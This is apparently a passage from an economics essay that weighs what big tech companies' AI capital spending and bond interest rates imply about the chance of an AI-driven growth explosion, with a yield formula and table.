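*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) infers growth from the capital spending of five big American technology companies. For the investment expected by 2027 to break even, AI companies' productivity has to rise about 2.7-fold. That alone would add 5 percentage points to total GDP growth by 2030.

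The paper then assumes a 50% chance of another jump of that size in each of two years. In its most extreme case, "singularity", GDP grows by an extra 58 percentage points by 2030, although the introduction gives about 40. Over three years, those figures amount to an extra 12–16% a year. Even then, growth would probably fall short of 30% in the United States, let alone the world. The 50% chance represents maximum uncertainty rather than an estimate of the odds. The investments might also lose money, which would make them a poor guide to growth.

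### What interest rates imply

If investors expected an industrial explosion soon, interest rates should be rising. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. Companies would also want to borrow heavily to build automated factories. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) summarise a version of this argument by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who add that a serious risk of AI killing everyone would also raise long-term rates, because people have little reason to save for a future they may not live to see.

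A simple calculation shows how large the effect might be. Suppose that a dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. If there is a probability p that people will be consuming X times as much as otherwise when a bond matures in T years, the bond's real yearly interest rate should be higher by

−ln(1 − p·(1 − 1/X)) / T.

The table applies this to a four-year bond, assuming consumption is 30% higher at maturity, and to a ten-year bond, assuming consumption is ten times as high.

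| Chance of an explosion | Increase in four-year rate | Increase in ten-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1 percentage points | 0.2 percentage points |
| 10% | 0.6 percentage points | 0.9 percentage points |
| 30% | 1.8 percentage points | 3.1 percentage points |

Bond markets show no sign of the larger increases. Inflation-adjusted yields are lower now than at the start of the 1990s productivity boom, according to Klein, who writes the newsletter *The Overshoot*. *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates*, from the large bond investor PIMCO, finds that long-term yields have tended to fall around major AI news, both before and after adjusting for inflation. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* looked at 17 AI events and found that the ten-year yield fell by 0.066 percentage points over three days. The paper interprets the drop as a sign that investors expect AI to improve the government's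 finances a little, which would make its debt safer.

Low interest rates are weaker evidence against fast growth than they seem, because uncertainty makes people want safe investments, which pushes rates down. In Wachter and Wachter's model, expected long-run growth rises to about 7% a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point. Government borrowing, central banks and fear of recession also affect rates, and could easily hide the effect of a 2% chance of an industrial explosion.

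Interest rates would reflect a 30% chance of an explosion much more clearly than a smaller chance, so bond investors as a group probably don't believe the chance is that high. They may not have thought about it much, though. Investors who do expect an explosion could also make more money by buying shares in chip makers than by betting against government bonds, and buying those shares would have little effect on interest rates.
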